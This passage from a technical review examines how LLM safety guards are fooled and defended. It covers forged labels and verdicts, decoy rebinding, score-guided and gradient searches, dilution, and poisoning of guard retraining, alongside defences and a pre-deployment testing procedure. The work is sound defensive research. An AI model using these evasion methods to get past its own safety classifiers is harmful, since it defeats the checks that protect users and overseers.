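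In the news experiment, Yao and colleagues asked the question a second time with different wording and the options reordered. Whenever the claim of certainty had hijacked the first answer, the second answer was also the attacker's target. Using a different model for the second opinion hardly helped, since it chose the same wrong topic on 99–100% of the first model's hijacks. An alarm that went off when the two answers disagreed or when confidence was low missed 99–100% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. On gpt-6-luna, the two answers disagreed on 7% of the clean calibration articles, so the researchers couldn't keep false alarms to 5%.

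Both wordings asked about the same thing, so this is a hard case for the idea. Azizi and colleagues did something similar with a guardrail. They gave the model the same decision under two sets of option names and blocked the action if the answers differed. An attacker who looked for text that worked under both sets got more prohibited actions through than one who targeted only one set. On LAYA-TD, the share of prohibited actions allowed rose from 52.5% to 71.6%.

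Questions about different things should fail together less often. A question about whether the text is meant to influence a classifier could be particularly useful, because an added claim or forged verdict might change its answer to "yes" while changing the others to "no". The jailbreak question in Li and colleagues' moderation test may have protected Jev from forged verdicts in this way.

Asking more questions also produces more false alarms. If each of four questions wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, together they could flag up to 8%. A fair test would therefore compare the four questions with a single question, with its threshold set to flag the same share of harmless texts. It would also let the attacker search for text that gets a "no" to all four questions at once.

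## Defences and how they hold up against an attacker who knows them

Confidence alarms and repeated questions are meant to catch a wrong verdict after the guard has given it. A developer can also change the guard's input so that attackers can't imitate its prompt, or train the guard to judge everything in the content slot. Kanwat tried both on Shieldstral, mainly against target rebinding, where the guard judges a harmless decoy instead of the real request. His best defence cut the bypass rate from 75% to about 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but it failed on nearly every item when the attacker could see the guard's scores and search for a way around it.

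### Changing the input

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the policy telling the guard to ignore instructions inside the content. It made no difference to the bypass rate, as Kanwat had predicted.

Kanwat did expect escaping to work. Escaping means altering the characters that give text a special role, as websites do to stop a visitor's comment from running as code. He tried three variants: altering the brackets around labels, removing the labels, and fencing off the content with a string the attacker couldn't guess. The forged question and document still cleared 88%, 91% and 93% of flagged requests. Escaping works on web pages because browsers have exact rules about which characters open a tag. Shieldstral, which has no such rules, accepted forgeries in seven label styles, so a damaged label may still look enough like a label. The result for removing labels is odd, because the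 same words without labels had cleared nothing in an earlier test. Perhaps the filter that removed the labels missed some styles.

A stricter method is to flag any text that contains something like a label. Kanwat's detector flagged text that matched a fixed list of English labels and chat markers, and passed everything else to the guard. It let through 23.2% of attacks from the types he had held back for testing. The attacks it let through all came from two groups that used Spanish or Chinese labels, so the figure mostly reflects gaps in the list.

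The detector's false alarms would be harder to fix. FAQs, forms, chat logs and JSON files contain many labels, and the detector and guard together flagged 58.6% of harmless texts of this kind, compared with 5.8% for the guard alone. A company that screens support tickets could hardly accept that rate. Splitting the text at the same labels and taking the highest score of any piece flagged only 9.8% of the harmless texts, but it missed about as many attacks and needed an extra run of the guard for every piece.

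### Markers that an attacker can't type

Two 2024 defences for chat models, StruQ and SecAlign, separate the developer's instructions from outside data with reserved tokens that, unlike plain-text labels, a user can't enter as text. StruQ trains the model to follow only the developer's instructions, and SecAlign adds training on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers.

Kanwat put the same kind of marker around a guard's content slot. His software converts the content to tokens separately, without recognising control markers, so a forged marker is treated as ordinary text. It then adds one reserved token before the content and another after it. The content can't produce either token, so it can't close its own slot. The software deletes nothing, so any forged labels remain readable inside the boundary.

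Without further training, adding boundary tokens did not lower Shieldstral's bypass rate, which was 76.8% with them and 75.0% without. The tokens did not appear in Shieldstral's pretraining, so the model had not learned to treat them as the edges of a document.

Developers who copy this design also have to check their tokenizer, because switching off control markers affects only the tokens it lists as special. Kanwat found that content could still produce 12 of the 26 added tokens in Qwen3Guard's vocabulary and 242 of 249 in ShieldGemma's. If a developer used one of those tokens as the boundary, an attacker could type it.

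### Teaching the guard to score the most harmful part

Kanwat's main defence is a form of training called segment-max self-distillation. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of a model supplies the answers that the model in training has to reproduce. Here the frozen guard supplies a target score for each training text:

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max f₀(s) over all parts s of c ),

where c is the whole content and f₀ is the frozen guard's score for a text.

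To make one training example, Kanwat takes a text from a public dataset and adds a forged question and a decoy. The frozen guard scores the combination, the original text alone and the decoy alone. The highest of the three scores becomes the target, and the guard in training, which receives only the combination, learns to give that score.

| Content | Whole text | Original text alone | Decoy alone | Target |
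|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmless decoy | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Harmless question, harmless decoy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Harmless question, harmful decoy | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two parts that are harmful only together | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

In the top row, the attack makes the frozen guard score the whole text incorrectly, but the guard scores the request correctly when given it alone. Training uses the request's score to correct the score for the whole text. The bottom row shows why the formula includes the whole text, although this helps only if the frozen guard can detect the combined harm.

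Kanwat knows where the parts begin because he assembled the examples himself. The trained guard doesn't need to split the text and still runs once per text. He used 5,000 texts, each once without an attack and twice with additions. He also included 1,250 harmless texts with label-like structure so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag structure alone. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

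The test attacks below used label styles, decoys and questions that did not appear in training. The last column covers harmless text followed by a forged task that is also harmless.

| Defence | Attacks that got through | Harmless structured text flagged | Harmless text with a forged task flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Boundary tokens only | 76.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Label detector | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
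| Splitting at labels, highest score | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Segment-max training (two runs) | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Segment-max training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Once the guard had the training, the boundary tokens added almost nothing against these attacks. However, every attack placed the forged task after the request, and Kanwat designed this version of the test after seeing a first round of results.

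The training also can't make the guard better at detecting harmful texts when there is no attack, because the guard learns from its own scores. Shieldstral caught 47.1% of the harmful test texts before the training and 46.4–46.7% after it, so more than half still pass without an attack. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.80, and the test sample was too small to rule out a somewhat larger loss.

### Harm placed after the decoy

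A simpler target would be the frozen guard's score for the original text alone. This gives the same answer as the full formula for a harmful request with a harmless decoy. But for a harmless question followed by a harmful decoy, the target in the example above would be 0.04, even though the decoy is harmful. A guard trained on many such examples learns to ignore text after a forged label. An attacker could then put the real request after a harmless question and a forged label.

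Kanwat trained a guard this way and tested it on harmless text followed by a forged task with a harmful decoy. It flagged only 0.8% of these inputs, while the segment-max guards flagged all of them, or 95.5–98.7% when the decoys were new. On the standard attacks, however, the simpler training did nearly as well, with a bypass rate of 2.1%. A developer who tested only with harmless decoys would therefore have deployed the guard without discovering this serious weakness.

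Ordinary adversarial training, which uses correct "safe" and "unsafe" labels in place of the frozen guard's scores, had a similar weakness and flagged only 8.0–8.6% of texts with trailing harm. Learning from correct labels greatly raised the share of plain harmful texts caught, to 83–85%, but it also led to 12.6–14.9% of benign texts being flagged instead of about 5%. Combining the two methods, by labelling each part correctly and taking the most harmful label, might keep the higher detection rate without missing trailing harm, but Kanwat didn't try this.

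### What the training costs on other guards

The same training cut the bypass rate on Llama Guard 3 1B from 82.0% to 2.5%, but it also caused many more false positives. The guard flagged 2.4% of harmless texts that carried a harmless forged task before training and 22.5% after. On Qwen3Guard, this false-positive rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%, and the training helped less because most of the attacks in this test were of a generic kind that Qwen3Guard already resisted. Kanwat says he doesn't know why false positives rose so much more than on Shieldstral.

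The damage seems to be limited to text that looks like a second grading task. On ordinary forms and logs, Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.4% before training and 23.0% after, although most of these test texts were also in its training data. Applications whose users paste in prompts or moderation logs would be affected most.

### Defences that learn what attacks look like

A guard that flags harmless text because it resembles an attack has learned a surface cue. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for such cues in chat models trained with StruQ and SecAlign and in several separate prompt filters.

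In one test, the chat models received two unrelated, harmless exam questions in a single prompt. On questions from the MMLU benchmark, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. Attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt, so the model could do well in training by ignoring whatever comes late. The test is a little unfair to these defences, though, because they are meant to stop a model from carrying out a second task in its input.

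The filters reacted to vocabulary, flagging harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. On 113 such prompts, Lakera's filter flagged 58.5%, Protect AI's 53.9% and Prompt Guard 2 11.5%. Li, Yu and colleagues compare these with much lower rates on other harmless prompts, and conclude that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one word, because the two sets contain different prompts and each prompt in the first set has three trigger words. Their other test is cleaner because it removes the trigger words from the same prompts. This lowered the rate by 30 points for Protect AI's filter, 11 for Lakera's and 10 for Prompt Guard 2, which then flagged only 1.7%. Trigger words clearly contribute to false alarms, but most of those from Lakera's filter had some other cause.

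An attacker can also exploit a guard's reliance on surface cues by avoiding them. Of the 10,000 attacked examples in Kanwat's training data, 9,480 had the forged task after the request and 162 had it before, so his guard had little chance to learn about forged tasks placed anywhere else.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned answer-grading judges on small sets of examples containing the strings that flip their verdicts. They report that this markedly reduced false approvals without harming the judges' evaluations in general. The result is encouraging because the fix needs few examples, but learning to resist known strings is easier than resisting new ones found by searching against the retrained judge.

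### An attacker who can see the scores

Kanwat ran that harder test on his own defence. For each of 50 harmful texts that the guard had flagged, a program made up to 300 attempts to find an addition that would get the text cleared, using the guard's score to guide its search. He also tried every form of attack in his benchmark as a fixed list, and repeated the guided search using only harmless prose, without labels or forged questions. The table shows how many of the 50 texts the guard cleared.

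| Attack | Original Shieldstral | After segment-max training | Training and boundary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 684 attacks | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Guided search, forged tasks allowed | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| Guided search, harmless prose only | 35 | 26 | not run |

A different search, which used the model's gradients, got all 20 texts that Kanwat tried past the trained guard. Boundary tokens helped noticeably only against the guided search, and two thirds of the texts still got through. That comparison rests on one training run of each guard.

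The full search got 47 texts past the classifier, and harmless prose was also enough for 26 of them. Those 26 were plain evasion that didn't need rebinding, so more training on forged tasks would not have stopped them.

The other 21 texts needed some forged structure, but these may not be cases of rebinding as Kanwat first described it. In most of the successful attacks the search found, the forged task came before the request, a position that training had barely covered. Many of the forged questions also had nothing to do with safety, although off-topic questions had almost always failed when they came after the request. Kanwat suggests that structure placed first may interfere with the question the guard is answering rather than with its choice of document, but his search can't separate this from the effect of better decoys.

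The guided search had better material as well as access to the scores, so the difference between 4 and 47 doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scores. The guided search could use 500 real user prompts as decoys, and every success used one of them, while the fixed list had only stock sentences. The search with harmless prose gives a fairer comparison, because its first attempt, made before it had seen any score, drew on the same prompts. That attempt got 6% of texts past the trained guard, and the rate rose to 52% after up to 300 attempts. On the original guard, it rose from 28% to 70%. Training therefore protects fairly well against harmless text chosen without seeing scores, but much less well against the best of several hundred attempts.

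A developer should still hide the scores, since an attacker can use them to see whether each change helped. Hiding them won't stop an attacker who has downloaded the same open-weight guard, and hiding the probabilities made little difference in the small search against Jev. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" can still keep trying, so limiting the number of attempts also matters.

Other guards have done no better against attackers with access to their weights. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) first applied a standard automated attack, aimed only at the chat model, to 50 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B still detected all of them, Llama Guard 4 detected 91.7% and Prompt Guard 2 detected 61.3%. When the attack also aimed to lower the guard's score, Llama Guard 3 detected 2% and the other two detected none, so Prompt Guard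 2's classification head gave it no protection against this attack. The paper attributes these results to the guard being separate from the chat model, which lets an attacker work on fooling each fairly independently.

### Better separation of instructions and data

Newer defences for chat models hold up better against adaptive attacks. According to *SecPO* (2026), recent attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. The paper's training method reduced the success rate of the strongest of three adaptive attacks from 94.0% to 13.3%. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds small learned gates to the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token influences the others. An adaptive attack that succeeded 85% of the time against SecAlign succeeded 10% of the time against this design. A stronger attacker with access to the weights could still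 reach the same success rate as on the other models, but needed three times as much computation.

These methods might help a guard that follows injected commands or accepts forged tasks. But a chat model can stay safe from an injected instruction by ignoring it, and a guard can't ignore text it has to judge. Even if a guard could always identify exactly which words came from the user, it would still have to classify them as harmful or harmless, and an attacker could still disguise them.

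### Asking which label better explains the text

LLaDA-Guard, from September 2026, attacks the problem of surface cues through the way a guard computes its score. An ordinary guard has to predict one label, and a few suspicious words may be enough for that. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, instead have the model predict the text from the label. They hide some of the words and let the model fill them in twice, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

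s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

and the guard flags the text if s is positive. If the hidden words have a probability of 0.02 under "unsafe" and 0.005 under "safe", then s is ln 4, or about 1.39. If both labels were equally likely to begin with, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.8. Statisticians call this a generative classifier, which is a different thing from a guard that generates a label word.

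The underlying model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. After training on 40,000 examples, it had the highest average F1 of the 13 guards compared, at 84.9% to WildGuard's 84.8%. It flagged none of the 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, while Granite Guardian flagged 10.6% of those with three such words.

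Another test kept a safe reply fixed and changed the user's prompt from safe to unsafe. A guard that judges the reply should give the same verdict for both prompts. The share of replies flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and an NVIDIA guard, because they use a separate prompt format for judging replies. A developer can therefore get this stability without a new kind of model.

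To isolate the effect of the scoring method, Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly. Average F1 across five datasets was about 4 points lower. But the model had been trained to reconstruct text, which put direct prediction at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use a model of the same type trained to predict labels.

None of these experiments attacked LLaDA-Guard. The researchers used existing benchmarks, some of which include jailbreaks written for chat models, and they warn against reading the results as a guarantee against adaptive jailbreaks. An attacker could try diluting a harmful request with harmless words, because the guard adds evidence from every part of the text into one total. If the request contributes +6 to the score and each of 80 added harmless words contributes −0.1, the total is −2 and the guard clears the text. Dilution may not be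 this easy, since LLaDA-Guard kept most of its accuracy when the researchers surrounded a harmful passage with more and more filler, but they didn't choose the filler to lower the score.

The method also takes more compute, because with the default settings the model makes six predictions for each text instead of the one an ordinary guard makes.

### Two arguments that perfect protection is impossible

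Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no perfect defence can exist. He builds on Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Roughly, under this theorem, any checker working from a finite set of rules leaves some true statement that it can't establish. Vassilev treats guardrails as such a checker and concludes that no set of them is robust. According to NIST's announcement, there will always be a way to prompt a system to disregard its rules.

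The argument from Gödel's theorem can apply only to guards that must let harmless messages through, because a guard that blocks every message is finite and no prompt gets past it. Every useful guard must let harmless messages through, but it doesn't have to prove that a text is harmful in order to block it. It could block everything it can't show to be safe, and then the gaps in what it can prove would cause false alarms instead of missed attacks. Useful guards therefore face a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, and Gödel's theorem doesn't determine where that trade-off lies.

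Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the structure of language models. They want a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, to depend only on what the untrusted text means and not on how someone has worded or encoded it. Their argument has three premises:

- The model turns the developer's words and the user's words into the same kind of internal representation.
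- The user's words influence the decision, because the model would otherwise be useless.
- Training covers only a finite number of wordings, while the number of ways to express the same request is practically unlimited.

The paper supports its first premise with a standard result about the lowest possible error rate when guessing which source a representation came from. With equal numbers from each source, that rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.9, even the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time. Overlap is certain for single words, since "the" has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. The model's later representations also depend on context, and the paper assumes that these overlap without proving it. It also dismisses markers between instructions and data because a user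 can type them, though this objection doesn't apply to boundary tokens like Kanwat's.

The paper's argument is persuasive mainly because of its third premise, that passing any finite number of tests can't prove that a model will treat every other wording the same way. That premise is correct, but the proof then moves from "training can't guarantee the same decision" to "the decision differs", which doesn't follow. For example, a guard that answers "unsafe" to everything treats all wordings alike, however little training it has had.

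Pant and colleagues exclude systems that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by design, or that leave decisions to a program outside the model. These designs are useful for agents, where an outside program can block a payment whatever the model has read. They're harder to apply to a guard, because its verdict has to depend on the untrusted text.

Neither argument provides a failure rate. Vassilev's conclusion fits a guard that fails on one prompt in a trillion as well as one that fails on every second prompt. The error rate in the inseparability paper measures wrong guesses about where a representation came from, and it doesn't translate into a bypass rate. The two can differ widely. When Pant and colleagues tried five well-known injection techniques on two chat models in the same paper, both models refused the harmful request every time, although the injected text changed the wording of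 their refusals.

Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompt that breaks a set of guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. He recommends constant testing, regular updates and plans for limiting the damage, so that attacks require more resources than attackers have. But attackers can also exploit the updates. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines an approach in which a language model writes variants of newly discovered attacks and the guard trains on them. An attacker can plant instructions in a submitted attack so that the variants train the guard to flag harmless text. The paper demonstrated this on Llama Guard 4, so developers should inspect new training data before using it.

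### Testing a guard before deployment

The results above suggest a procedure that a small team could follow.

1. Fix the whole system first, including the policy, prompt layout, threshold and the code that reads the verdict. Set the threshold on the application's own harmless traffic, and include forms, logs, quoted prompts and text about prompt injection.
2. Measure how many harmful texts the guard catches without an attack, and keep those for the attacks. Use several hundred if possible. If no attack succeeds on 300 texts, the 95% interval for the bypass rate still reaches about 1.3%.
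3. Add harmless filler, commands, false claims and imitations of the guard's own format. Put them before, after and around the harmful text, in every language the application accepts.
4. Swap the roles, so that harmless text comes first and the harmful part comes after a forged label. This catches a guard that has learned to stop reading.
5. Let an attacker who knows the defence search for additions, once with the scores and once with only the verdicts, and count a text as lost if any attempt clears it. A fixed set of attacks tests only whether the guard recognises known injections, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out.
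6. Check that the search works on an undefended guard. The researchers behind *RAISED* (2026), a defence for agents, ran an adaptive attack that made no progress on most of the systems they tried. They left those runs out of their results because a failed search is not evidence of robustness.
7. Calculate the share of all harmful texts that would get through, which is 1 − r(1 − b) if the guard catches a share r without an attack and the bypass rate is b. With Shieldstral's detection rate of about 47%, this is 53% at a bypass rate of 1% and 97% at a bypass rate of 94%.
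8. Send the cleared texts to the assistant or agent behind the guard and see what it does with them. Kanwat advises developers never to act on a guard's verdict alone. For an agent, that means a separate check on any payment, deletion or message before it goes out.
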